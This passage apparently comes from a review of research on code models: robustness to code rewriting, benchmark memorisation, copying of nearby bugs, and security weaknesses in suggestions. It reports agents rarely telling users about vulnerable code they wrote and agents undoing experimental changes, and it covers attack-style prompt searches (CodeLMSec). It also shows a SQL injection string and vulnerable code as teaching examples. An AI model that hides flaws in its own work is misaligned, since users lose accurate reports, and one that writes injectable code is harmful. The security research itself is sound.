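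In one set of tests, Spiess and colleagues restructured the functions, for instance by swapping branches or inserting dead code. In another, they replaced the names with common names that came from other projects and were unrelated to the function.

| Model | Original code | Restructured code | Renamed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
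| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

Renaming lowered the 14 models' scores by 4.3 points on average, or 2.8 points without GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is newer and larger than GPT-5 Nano but was less steady, so newer models were not always steadier.

The study also kept the code the same and changed the inputs. GPT-5.2 predicted 80% of the new outputs correctly, but it got every input right for only 56% of the functions. If its errors had been spread at random over ten inputs per function, it would have got every input right for only about 10% of them, so the errors were concentrated in certain functions. Gemini 3 Pro got every input right for 97% of the functions.

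A further test makes GPT-5.2's drop harder to interpret. Spiess and colleagues added prompt instructions telling the models to track types and report any exception, Python's term for an error raised while the code runs. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 scored only 76% on the original functions and inputs, almost exactly its score on rewritten code under the old prompt. It now wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, but most of the loss remains unexplained.

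A different prompt has the same effect as renaming variables, so the 23-point fall doesn't show that renaming destroys GPT-5.2's understanding of code. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 had memorised the benchmark in its usual wording, and that 76% is closer to what it can work out at its default settings, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

### Revising code after a review

In *Consistent or Sensitive?*, Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) tested five tools that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment, such as a request to check for a missing value. They took 2,032 Java methods from real code reviews and applied nine kinds of behaviour-preserving change, one at a time, producing more than 10,000 variants. The tools ranged from a small model trained for the task to DeepSeek V3. One was ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results partly describe an older generation of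 models.

The share of correct revisions fell by up to 45.3%. Reordering the control flow and altering how values pass through the method did the most harm, more than inserting dead code. Changes close to the lines the reviewer had commented on also did more harm than distant ones. Pirouzkhah and colleagues tried repeating those lines in the prompt, placing the comment inside the code and asking for a step-by-step explanation, but none of these helped much.

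Two features of the design can inflate the drop. First, the study tested each tool only on methods that the tool had revised correctly in their original form, so its score could only stay the same or fall. A tool that answers randomly and is right 60% of the time would start at 100% on the methods it got right, then drop to 60% when run again on those same methods, without any change to the code. Rerunning the tools on the unchanged methods would show how much of the 45.3% comes from this effect.

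Second, a revision counted as correct only if it exactly matched the programmer's own revision, rewritten in the same way. One of the nine changes wraps a method in a redundant error handler, so a tool that fixed the reviewer's problem and also removed the handler would fail, even though its code might be better than the expected answer.

### Agents working in rewritten repositories

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested coding agents on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software issues. The agent receives a project and a description of the issue, and its solution must pass a set of tests. The experiment ran Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 in each of two agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its conversation. Each combination was tested on 28 tasks from Verified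 and 26 from Pro.

For each variant of a project, a program picked three of 14 behaviour-preserving changes at random and applied them in many places, always including the files that needed fixing. Together they typically targeted about 7% of the lines. Some changes were routine, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Others added decoys, such as an unused piece of text containing a keyword from the issue, which appeared when the agent searched for that word. To check all 14 changes, Mahmud and colleagues ran the test suites of three projects, nearly 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before.

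An agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so a single failure after rewriting proves little. Each combination therefore attempted each original task 20 times and each of 20 variants once, which adds up to 17,280 runs. Running each variant only once may look careless, but it gives the most precise average for the money. If σ² is the variation in difficulty between variants, ν the agent's own randomness, *R* the total number of runs and *K* the number of runs per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate is:

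(Kσ² + ν) / R

With σ² = 0.02, ν = 0.10 and 20 runs, the standard error is about 8 points for 20 variants run once each, and 10 points for four variants run five times each. Repeating a variant only averages out the agent's randomness, while adding a new one also averages out differences in difficulty between variants.

Rewriting lowered the success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark. In six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16, so rewriting has an effect, but usually a small one. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro.

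### Why the ranking changed with the framework

The simpler framework, mini-SWE-agent, lost less on average, but individual models varied a lot.

| Loss in success rate, in points | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four models, Verified | 1.34 | 1.88 |
| Average of four models, Pro | 1.88 | 3.65 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B, Verified | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5, Verified | 2.7 | 0.5 |

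On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was the steadiest model in one framework and the least steady in the other. The frameworks give a model different views of the same project. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has only a command line, and everything it reads stays in one conversation. OpenCode has 13 tools, including separate search and editing tools, and passes parts of the work to subagents with their own contexts. A decoy does harm only if the agent finds it, which depends on how the agent searches and what stays in its context from earlier steps. Mahmud and colleagues therefore treat steadiness as a property of the model, framework and tasks together. Their experiment doesn't show which features of the frameworks matter.

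Chance probably accounts for some of the reshuffling. With 28 tasks and 20 runs of each kind, the standard error of a model's average loss can be as large as two points, so models a point or two apart can't be reliably ranked. The losses were also concentrated in a few tasks. Three tasks produced about two thirds of the 6.7-point fall for Claude Opus 4.5, and its solve rate on one of them fell by 50 points. MiniMax in OpenCode solved another task 55 points more often after the rewriting. A different selection of tasks could easily produce another ranking.

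### Renaming a whole project

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, a Delft thesis by Drăgoi (2026), found no general loss of performance. It tested Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex, with GPT-5.1-codex, on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Drăgoi's tool renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task, using names that a language model had suggested as suitable. Two further versions also restructured the control flow, and one of those shuffled the order of the methods as well. The agents attempted each version ten times.

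Claude Code's average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points on the rewritten versions, while Codex's change ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 1.3. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a separate rank-based test did find that Claude Code performed better with all the code changes applied than with none. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code made Claude Code read more of the project before acting.

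A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent, so Drăgoi also tested for equivalence. For Claude Code, 19 of 25 tasks stayed within 2.5 points of the original score, as did 13 of 24 for Codex. Results for the other tasks were inconclusive because scores varied so much between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points for Codex. Drăgoi concludes that the agents are "in practice, most likely robust".

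The scoring makes this result weaker than it looks. Drăgoi measured the share of tests passed, while Mahmud and colleagues required a solution to pass all of them. Many of the tests check features that already worked. If 195 of a task's 200 tests pass before the agent starts, a patch that fixes nothing and breaks nothing scores 97.5%. The share of tests passed can therefore barely change while the number of solved tasks falls.

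Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found much larger losses. Using all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they reworded the issue, renamed everything that belonged to the project, reordered the definitions within files and rewrote the code near the fault. A translator showed the agent the new names and converted the names in its commands back to the real ones. With all four changes, every model's success rate fell.

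| Model | Original | All four changes | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its loss isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most two.

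The choice of new names may explain part of the difference from Drăgoi's result. Drăgoi's tool looked for names that fitted what the code did. Chen and colleagues replaced names piece by piece, so that `QuerySet`, a class for database queries, became `LedgerSuite`. This removes a useful description as well as a familiar name. A human programmer new to the project would probably work more slowly with `LedgerSuite` too.

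### Can an agent absorb the changes by reading and testing?

Agents seem to make up for some of the lost clues with extra work. Chen and colleagues broke down the actions of two models and found that, for both, more than 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the project. In one task from the web framework Django, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same solution. Mahmud and colleagues also found that costs on SWE-bench Verified rose by 4.0% to 22.9% in all eight combinations, even when they counted only successful runs. The success rate can therefore stay the same while the user pays more and waits longer.

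Running tests doesn't always help. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' cases, a test failed because of the agent's own edit, but a nearby log message contained text that the rewriting had split in two. The agent, using Kimi, attributed the failure to the split text and submitted the faulty solution. Other agents noticed the strange code and restored the project from its version history, which removed the changes the experiment depended on. This happened so often in early trials that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys.

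None of these experiments switched off only an agent's ability to run tests, so we can't tell how much the tests contribute. Agents can be compared only indirectly with models that work without test feedback, and the gap may be modest. In an earlier experiment on repairing Java bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell by up to 4.1% on rewritten code, which is within the range of losses for agents.

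Agents must also respond to changes that matter, as well as ignore harmless ones. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested 17 agent systems, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by making a relevant update to the project while the agent was working. Agents that succeeded without the update often failed with it. Some lost valid work or relied on outdated evidence, and the original tests could miss these failures. An agent that paid little attention to the surrounding code might do well on harmless rewrites but badly on this test.

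### Memorised tasks and faulty tests

A model that has memorised a task scores too high on the original, and rewriting the code can remove that advantage without making the task harder. Chen and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models a task's identifier and small parts of its description, without the project. For each model, more than 65% of the tasks showed evidence of leaked knowledge, such as the name of a file that needed changing. For more than 18%, the model could reproduce details of the actual solution or its tests.

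Chen and colleagues then repeated the rewriting experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both before and after the changes, although it took 8% more actions after them. They conclude that rewriting removes familiar clues and doesn't make the tasks harder.

The result supports them, but 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, and random variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small. A larger set of new tasks, tested with several models, would give a much firmer answer.

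Memorisation can also make a model look steadier than it is, as it may have done for Copilot in the CCTEST study. Many of Mahmud and colleagues' changes leave file and function names alone, so a small drop in score on a well-known benchmark could mean that the model understood the rewritten code or that it recognised the names and relied on its memory of the original.

Faulty benchmark tests distort the results in other ways. If tests reject a quarter of all correct solutions, a true fall from 80% to 72% is measured as a fall from 60% to 54%, six points instead of eight. Tests that are too lenient can hide a loss completely. Tests can also depend on exact names. In Drăgoi's experiment, 78 runs scored zero because the code didn't compile, and in 46 of them the agent had given a new class or method the wrong name, although the instructions specified the right one. These failures were spread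 evenly over the original and rewritten versions, so they added noise without favouring either.

Contradictory instructions can have the same effect. One task in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment came from the forum software NodeBB. Meeting the task's requirements broke an existing test, but the description prohibited changing tests. Three models went back and forth between the code and the description, which raised their costs. A successful run met the same conflict but left its code unchanged. Results on this task varied widely between models and frameworks, and much of that variation reflects how agents respond to an impossible request rather than to the rewritten code.

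## What do completion models do when the surrounding code contains or invites a bug?

Unlike a renamed variable, a bug in the prompt may call for a different suggestion that compensates for it. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found that models rarely adapt. One wrong operator in the prompt cut the models' pass rates from over 40% to below 5%. Models also make mistakes when the prompt is correct but the next line is one that programmers once got wrong.

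### One wrong operator

Dinh and colleagues built a benchmark called buggy-HumanEval from HumanEval's reference solutions. They replaced an operator with its opposite, such as `+` with `-`, and kept the change only if the altered solution failed a test. They then cut the solution off at or after the changed line and had a model write the rest. Each buggy prompt is paired with a clean one, cut at the same line but without the change. One change can produce several prompts, so 107 problems yielded 1,896 pairs.

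One problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. In this buggy prompt, shown here with shorter variable names, the `==` was originally `!=`:

```python
for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
    for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
        if i == j:
            gap = abs(a - b)
```

The original code compares numbers at different positions, but the buggy version compares each number with itself, so the distance is always zero. CodeGen-2B usually continued both versions the same way, returning `True` if the distance was below the threshold. In the buggy version, this completion makes the function return `True` for any non-empty list.

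A companion benchmark, buggy-FixEval, uses real mistakes from programming contests. Dinh and colleagues paired a user's rejected program with the same user's accepted one and used the first half of each as a prompt. In one pair, the program should check whether a word ends in the letter `"s"`, but the rejected version compares the last letter with `s`, the variable that holds the whole word. The two prompts had to be fewer than 20 character edits apart, which excluded most rewrites. Dinh and colleagues read 492 such pairs and kept 292.

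Each model generated 100 completions per prompt, and its score was the share of finished programs that passed all the tests. Dinh and colleagues averaged the scores within each problem before averaging across problems, because a single problem supplied 180 of the buggy-HumanEval prompts.

| Pass rate | CodeGen-2B | CodeGen-16B | InCoder-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| buggy-HumanEval, clean prompt | 54.9% | 68.9% | 50.6% |
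| buggy-HumanEval, buggy prompt | 3.1% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| buggy-HumanEval, no draft code | 9.3% | 20.2% | 6.9% |
| buggy-FixEval, clean prompt | 37.8% | 49.4% | 32.3% |
| buggy-FixEval, buggy prompt | 4.3% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| buggy-FixEval, no draft code | 8.6% | 17.6% | 6.4% |

The models did worse with a buggy draft than with only the problem description, so the harm from the bug outweighed the benefit of the correct lines around it. The benchmark deliberately includes only bugs that make the original ending fail, so a model that ignores the bug and writes that ending always scores zero.

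On buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen-2B mostly completed the code as if the bug were not there. In 90% of the failed cases, its most common completion was the same for the buggy prompt as for the clean one. When Dinh and colleagues attached the completions written for buggy prompts to the clean prompts instead, 40.8% of the programs passed.

On buggy-FixEval, the same swap raised the pass rate only from 4.3% to 4.6%. Either the real mistakes changed what the model wrote, or the swapped halves didn't fit together. The idea that the model ignores the bug therefore explains the results well for the flipped operators but not for the contest programs.

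### Continue the draft or change it?

A model can sometimes make a program work without changing the flawed line. In the list problem, one prompt ended at `if i == j:` and CodeGen-2B wrote `continue`, which skips comparing a number with itself. It then compared the remaining pairs correctly, so the changed operator was no longer a bug.

In 25 of the contest pairs, the rejected draft would give a wrong answer for some input however it was completed, for instance because it printed something under the wrong condition. Dinh and colleagues kept these pairs, so about 9% of the benchmark is impossible to pass.

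Dinh and colleagues argue that a tool should treat a draft as a hint of what the programmer wants and propose a change where it looks wrong. A next edit suggestion can do this, but an ordinary completion can't. It is hard to tell which part is wrong, though. The benchmark prompts include a description of the task, but in an editor there is often nothing to show whether the programmer meant `==` or `!=`. A tool that kept changing intended code would soon annoy programmers, and Dinh and colleagues' correction methods lowered the pass rate on prompts without bugs.

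### Newer models still copy nearby mistakes

CodeGen and InCoder date from 2022, but *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including Kimi-K2 and GPT-4o, on adapting existing code to a new project. In one task, the program stores settings as flags with the values 1, 2, 4 and so on, and must combine two of them. It should use bitwise OR, written `|`, but the reused code adds the numbers. Both operations give 3 for flags 1 and 2, but when flag 1 is combined with itself, OR correctly gives 1 while addition gives 2, which is a different flag.

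All four models kept the `+`, and GPT-4o assigned it a probability of 100%. When Zhang and colleagues left the operator blank or replaced it with `-`, GPT-4o wrote the correct `|`. So it could infer which operator the project needed, but the plausible `+` led it to the wrong answer.

On the full benchmark of 3,683 such bugs, the best model, Kimi-K2, passed the tests in 55.93% of cases. Language models wrote the bugs by filling gaps in working code without seeing the rest of the project. Because the bugs are code that language models generate as plausible completions, they may be harder for models than human mistakes.

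Even commented-out code can lead a completion model to reproduce a defect. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, took 1,000 Python files with a known defect, removed the defective code and put it back nearby as a comment. They had GitHub Copilot and the AI code editor Cursor fill the gap, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A static analyser found the defect again in up to 58.17% of the results. Telling the tools to ignore the commented code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

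The comment in this experiment contained exactly the code missing from the gap, so restoring it was a reasonable guess. Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities, and 340 concerned maintainability. But commented-out code is common. Huang and colleagues found it in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects.

Next edit suggestions can draw on code no longer in the file. Lyu and colleagues found that the edit history sent to the model includes changes the programmer has undone, so an insecure line can influence later suggestions even after the programmer has rejected it.

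The most recent evidence comes from Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They removed code from real C and C++ projects at places where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred, such as a missing check that data fits its buffer, and had a coding agent write the missing part. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

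All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with its rate of secure code falling from 91% to 42%. Asking agents to follow the project's style increased the gaps to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about copied bugs, or giving a general security reminder, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points.

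A solution counted as secure if the project compiled and a known attack no longer crashed it. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the new code worked as intended, so the 91% may include some code that is secure but doesn't work. This affects the absolute rates more than the gap between the two versions, because the task was the same in both.

The gap was much smaller, at 7.8 points, when three of the agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. Copying may therefore matter most when an agent has to read the existing code to do its task, but the two experiments also differed in language and type of flaw.

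### Sound code before an old mistake

The code in a prompt can also be correct but end just before a line that a programmer once got wrong. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* using Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their fixes. They selected 546 bugs whose fixes changed existing lines. For each bug, they gave seven models the code before the buggy line and compared the first line each model wrote with the buggy and fixed versions.

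In one case, the program needs `p2.getPathIterator(null)`, but the original programmer had written `p1` instead of `p2`. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues measured the similarity of two lines by averaging their edit similarity with a second score, C/L. Here *L* is the length of the longer line and *C* is the length of the longest series of characters that occurs in both lines in the same order:

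similarity = ½ × (C/L + edit similarity)

A suggestion counted as correct if it matched or was closer to the fixed line, and as buggy if it matched or was closer to the buggy line. If it scored below 0.4 against both, it counted as neither.

| Suggestions out of 546 | Exactly the fixed line | Closer to the fixed line | Exactly the buggy line | Closer to the buggy line | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
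| GPT-4o | 151 | 26 | 152 | 32 | 185 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 107 | 59 | 95 | 218 |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 88 | 18 | 102 | 304 |
| Average of seven models | 71 | 80 | 59 | 90 | 246 |

On average, the models produced 151 correct and 149 buggy suggestions. Guo and colleagues conclude that models are almost equally likely to produce correct and buggy completions in bug-prone code. But 45% of the suggestions resembled neither the correct nor the buggy line, and nobody checked whether those worked.

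The balance between correct and buggy completions also varied by statement type. Variable declarations were correct more than twice as often as they were buggy, while for method calls it was the other way round. The figures for method calls rest on only 31 suggestions across all seven models, so they are a weak basis for a general rule.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues also had the models complete 546 ordinary lines of similar structure, mostly from the same files. GPT-4 exactly matched the correct line in 12.27% of the bug-prone tasks and 29.85% of the ordinary ones. It exactly matched the buggy line in another 10.81% of the bug-prone tasks, which accounts for more than half of the difference. The bug-prone lines were therefore not much harder to predict, but GPT-4 often predicted the buggy version.

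The study's abstract states that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical bug, but the published counts give 39.8% (415 of 1,043 buggy suggestions), and averaging the seven models' separate rates gives 36.7%. GPT-4o produced 152 of the 415 exact repeats. They made up 82.6% of its buggy suggestions, compared with 15.0% for Gemma.

### What similarity to a buggy line can prove

An exact repeat of the buggy line is good evidence of a fault, because the project's developers later had to change that line. It isn't conclusive, since the model might have gone on to write something that made up for it. The "closer to" categories are much weaker evidence. Suppose the buggy condition was `i <= n` and the fix was `i < n`, where both variables are whole numbers:

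| Suggestion | Similarity to buggy `i <= n` | Similarity to fixed `i < n` | Counted as | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i <= n - 1` | 0.60 | 0.50 | buggy | correct |
| `i < m` | 0.67 | 0.80 | correct | wrong, unless `m` equals `n` |

The buggy and fixed lines often differ by only a few characters, so a loosely similar suggestion can be classed as correct or buggy almost by chance. This alone would push the ratio of correct to buggy suggestions towards one to one. Among exact matches, the models wrote the fixed line 495 times and the buggy line 415 times.

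Guo and colleagues had ten people sort 300 suggestions into the same categories. The score matched their choice for 84% of the suggestions, but for only 76 of the 103 they considered close to the correct line. They judged the lines by reading them, so this doesn't establish that the code worked.

Exact repeats don't prove memorisation either. A programmer wrote `p1` because it looked natural there, and a model trained on programmers' code may produce it for similar reasons, without having memorised the line. Still, one comparison suggests that GPT-4o had memorised parts of Defects4J, particularly its well-known bugs and their fixes. It reproduced either the buggy or the fixed line in 55.5% of the bug-prone tasks, but the correct line in only 33.5% of the ordinary ones.

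The other comparison uses ConDefects, a collection of programming mistakes from 2021 to 2023 that are less likely to be in the training data. On ConDefects, exact repeats made up 117 of GPT-4o's 567 buggy suggestions, or 20.6%, compared with 82.6% on Defects4J. Gemma's rate rose slightly, from 15.0% to 19.4%, so the drop did not occur in every model.

The errors persisted without the repeats. On ConDefects, GPT-4o produced 542 correct suggestions and 567 buggy ones, and Gemma did worse, with 407 correct and 577 buggy. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, produced 192 correct and 178 buggy suggestions on Defects4J. Guo and colleagues considered such models too slow for completion and left R1 out of the main experiment.

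All these models predate 2026, and they were given only the code before the cursor. Modern editors also send the code after it, which might have led GPT-3.5 to use `p2`. The error rates therefore can't be applied to current completion systems.

### When every variant gets the same wrong line

If the model completes all ten variants of a prompt with the buggy `p1.getPathIterator(null)`, CCTEST has no outlier to flag. If it completes nine that way and correctly uses `p2` in the tenth, CCTEST's strictest setting flags only the correct suggestion.

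How often all variants of a prompt produce the wrong line depends on whether they fail independently. If each of ten variants had a separate 50% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong for only about one prompt in a thousand. But a model with the same 50% error rate might get half of all prompts wrong whatever the variables are called, and comparing variants would then find none of the errors.

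The evidence suggests that models tend to repeat the same error across versions of a prompt. CodeGen-2B usually kept the same completion even after a change that reversed a condition, so renaming a variable would probably not have changed it. Repeated mistakes were also the main reason Wang and Zhu's method missed faulty programs. But neither Dinh and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tried rewriting their prompts without changing the meaning, so nobody knows what share of these particular errors would be missed by comparing completions.

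Comparing more answers doesn't necessarily help. In the flags example, sampling GPT-4o again would give the same `+`, and so would the other three models. Guo and colleagues tried choosing the most typical suggestion from several models, but correct and buggy suggestions remained about equally common.

A tester can also reverse the relation by making a change that should matter and flagging the system if its suggestion stays the same. Dinh and colleagues similarly describe the problem in their task as too little sensitivity rather than too much. This test would expose the unchanged ending in the list example, but it would also raise false alarms, because a closing `return False` may be right whichever operator came earlier.

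Asking the model to review its work is another check that doesn't depend on disagreement. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without being asked, they rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sun and colleagues asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents report a flaw in code that has none.

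## How are insecure, outdated and invented suggestions found?

Testers search suggestions for specific faults, including security weaknesses, outdated function calls, packages that don't exist and leaked passwords. Such a search can find an insecure line that appears in every suggestion, which comparing the suggestions would miss. The result is usually a percentage, which depends on the model, the choice of prompts and what the detector can recognise.

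### From a weakness to a verdict

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested Copilot with a procedure that later researchers have often adapted:

1. Choose a weakness from the CWE catalogue. Pearce and colleagues used 18 of the 25 that the catalogue's publisher, MITRE, ranked as most dangerous in 2021.
2. Write short, unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could introduce that weakness. The prompt itself must not already contain it.
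3. Collect up to 25 suggestions for each program, and discard duplicates and code that doesn't compile.
4. Scan each finished program for the chosen weakness with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser. Where CodeQL can't judge the case, inspect the code by hand.

One of their prompts concerns SQL injection, a weakness that lets a user's input change the meaning of a database command. Shortened and with the comment reworded, it looks like this:

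```python
# remove this address from every mailing list
# and return how many lists it was on
def remove_email(email):
    db = get_db_connection()
    # <- Copilot continues here

@app.route('/email/unsubscribe_all', methods=['GET'])
def unsubscribe_all():
    email = request.args.get('email')
    count = remove_email(email)
```

A careless completion would paste the address into the command:

```python
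    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

If an attacker submits `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the command deletes every row where the email is empty or where 1 equals 1, which means all of them. A secure completion passes the address separately, so the database treats it purely as a value:

```python
    cur.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
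```

CodeQL can distinguish the two by following `email` from the web request to the database command. In the careless version, the user's input becomes part of the command's text, so CodeQL reports CWE-89 (SQL injection).

Copilot's top suggestion for this prompt was secure, but six of its 25 suggestions were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues counted only definite cases, so they passed code that built a command insecurely but never executed it. They didn't check whether the code did what the comment asked. They scanned only for SQL injection and ignored other weaknesses, such as the database password `root` written in the full prompt's code.

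They then tried 16 variations of the prompt. When the comment said "delete" instead of "remove", nine of 25 suggestions were vulnerable, and when a comment claimed that an injection vulnerability had been fixed, 12 were. With so few suggestions, chance could explain either increase. Nearby code had a much clearer effect. With a secure database function above the gap, none of 18 suggestions was vulnerable, but with an insecure one, 17 of 18 were. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in coding agents five years later.

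### Copilot in 2021 and 2023

Pearce and colleagues' best-known result is that about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable. It combines three quite different experiments.

| Experiment | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 54 scenarios in C and Python, covering 18 weaknesses | 1,084 | 44.0% |
| 17 versions of the SQL prompt | 407 | 37.3% |
| 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for designing hardware | 198 | 28.3% |

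*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot and found 112 vulnerable suggestions out of 411, or 27.25%. It gave the earlier rate as 36.54%, but the original Python rate was 38.35%. The replication's table contains a copying error for one scenario about hard-coded passwords, listing one vulnerable suggestion out of 22 where the original study lists 11 out of 21.

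The size of the improvement depends on how it is calculated.

| Vulnerable Python suggestions | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions together | 38% | 27% |
| Without four scenarios that needed different scanner rules | 38% | 31% |
| Average of the 29 scenarios' rates | 41% | 21% |

Pearce and colleagues had used custom CodeQL rules for the four scenarios left out of the second row, but those rules didn't work with the 2023 version. Majdinasab and colleagues used other rules instead and found no vulnerable suggestions in these scenarios. Three of the four involved hard-coded passwords, which GitHub started filtering out in February 2023. Copilot may therefore have improved, the new rules may have missed vulnerabilities, or both.

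The third row differs because some scenarios have many more suggestions than others. The replication treated programs as duplicates even if their variable names differed, which left one scenario with a single suggestion and another with 32. Because both studies removed duplicates, neither measured how often a user would see insecure code. If Copilot gives the same secure answer 24 times and an insecure one once, half of its distinct suggestions are insecure.

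The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 58% to 44% in the SQL scenarios, but some weaknesses became more common. In scenarios about deserialisation, where a program reads untrusted data in a way that can let an attacker run code, the share rose from 29% to 61%.

### Attacking the code of newer models

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparable measurement. It tested 32 models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 programming tasks in five languages. Each prompt gives the model a function's signature, a comment and the available imports, without mentioning security, and the model writes the body. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness.

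Their main measure, the functionality-security gap, is the share of programs that work but fail the security test. Among the newest flagship models from the seven families, the gap ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap was about 30% for both OpenAI's and Google's 2024 flagships. OpenAI's fell to about 10% with GPT-5, then rose slightly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's fell to about 24% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rose again. But this measure understates the progress of models that have become better at programming, because only working programs can count towards the gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro's code worked in 69% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 94%. Among those working programs, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%.

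Nearly all the models produced code vulnerable to log injection. The code wrote a user's message to a log file without removing line breaks, so an attacker could add a fake entry on a new line. Some newer models also made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided. In one search task, code from earlier models looked for plain text, while code from the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a type of search pattern. A malicious regular expression can keep the program busy for a very long time.

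These results don't apply directly to completion in an editor. Most of the newest models in the study reason before answering, which takes too long for an inline suggestion. The smallest model with a published size had 27 billion parameters, compared with Mellum's 4 billion. Smaller models may well do worse. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared compact models with flagships from the same family, and the compact model had the larger gap in eight of the nine comparisons with a significant difference.

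### Code that people kept

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studies AI-generated code that people had published, instead of prompting for weaknesses. The researchers searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot", read the results and left out simple programming exercises. This gave them 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 from Copilot and the rest from two similar tools.

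In one study, researchers scanned each file with CodeQL and a second analyser, Bandit for Python or ESLint for JavaScript, and removed false alarms by hand. They found security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files. Copilot's chat assistant fixed up to 55.5% of the problems when asked to repair the flagged code.

These percentages look similar to the 27% from the Copilot replication, but they measure something different:

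- Programmers had chosen to keep this code and may have edited it. Pearce and colleagues counted suggestions that a user might have rejected.
- Most of the files had no particular connection to security, whereas every test scenario was designed to invite a weakness.
- Fu and colleagues counted weaknesses of any kind, and found 43. The scenario tests looked for one at a time.
- The files averaged 181 lines, compared with 40 for the programs in the replication. If a 40-line program has a 10% chance of containing a weakness, a 181-line file of the same quality has a chance of about 38%.

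The sample also covers only people who said they had used an AI tool, mostly in small projects with few followers. Fu and colleagues relied on project descriptions that credited the tool with all the code for more than half of the files.

The study has no comparison group of human-written files from similar projects, so it can't show whether Copilot made the code less secure. Majdinasab and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to testing this. Copilot received the code leading up to vulnerabilities that programmers had introduced. It repeated the vulnerability in 33% of cases and wrote the later fix in 25%.

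### Searching for prompts that produce insecure code

Hand-written scenarios can only cover situations that their authors think of. CodeLMSec, which Hajipour and colleagues published in 2024, automates the search. A completion model normally receives a prompt *x* and writes code *y*. The search works backwards from code with a known weakness and looks for a prompt that would lead to it. In simplified form:

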